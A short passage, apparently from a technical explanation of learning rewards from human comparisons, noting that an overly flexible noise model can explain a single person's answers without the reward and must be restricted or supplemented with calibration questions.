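At that point, the learner with six features could still fall back on human labels. A robot that questions one person has no separate source of trusted answers. If its noise model can explain every answer without using the reward, as in Xing's example with a separate default for each pair, no choice of comparisons will help. The designer has to restrict the noise model or get other evidence, such as answers to calibration questions.
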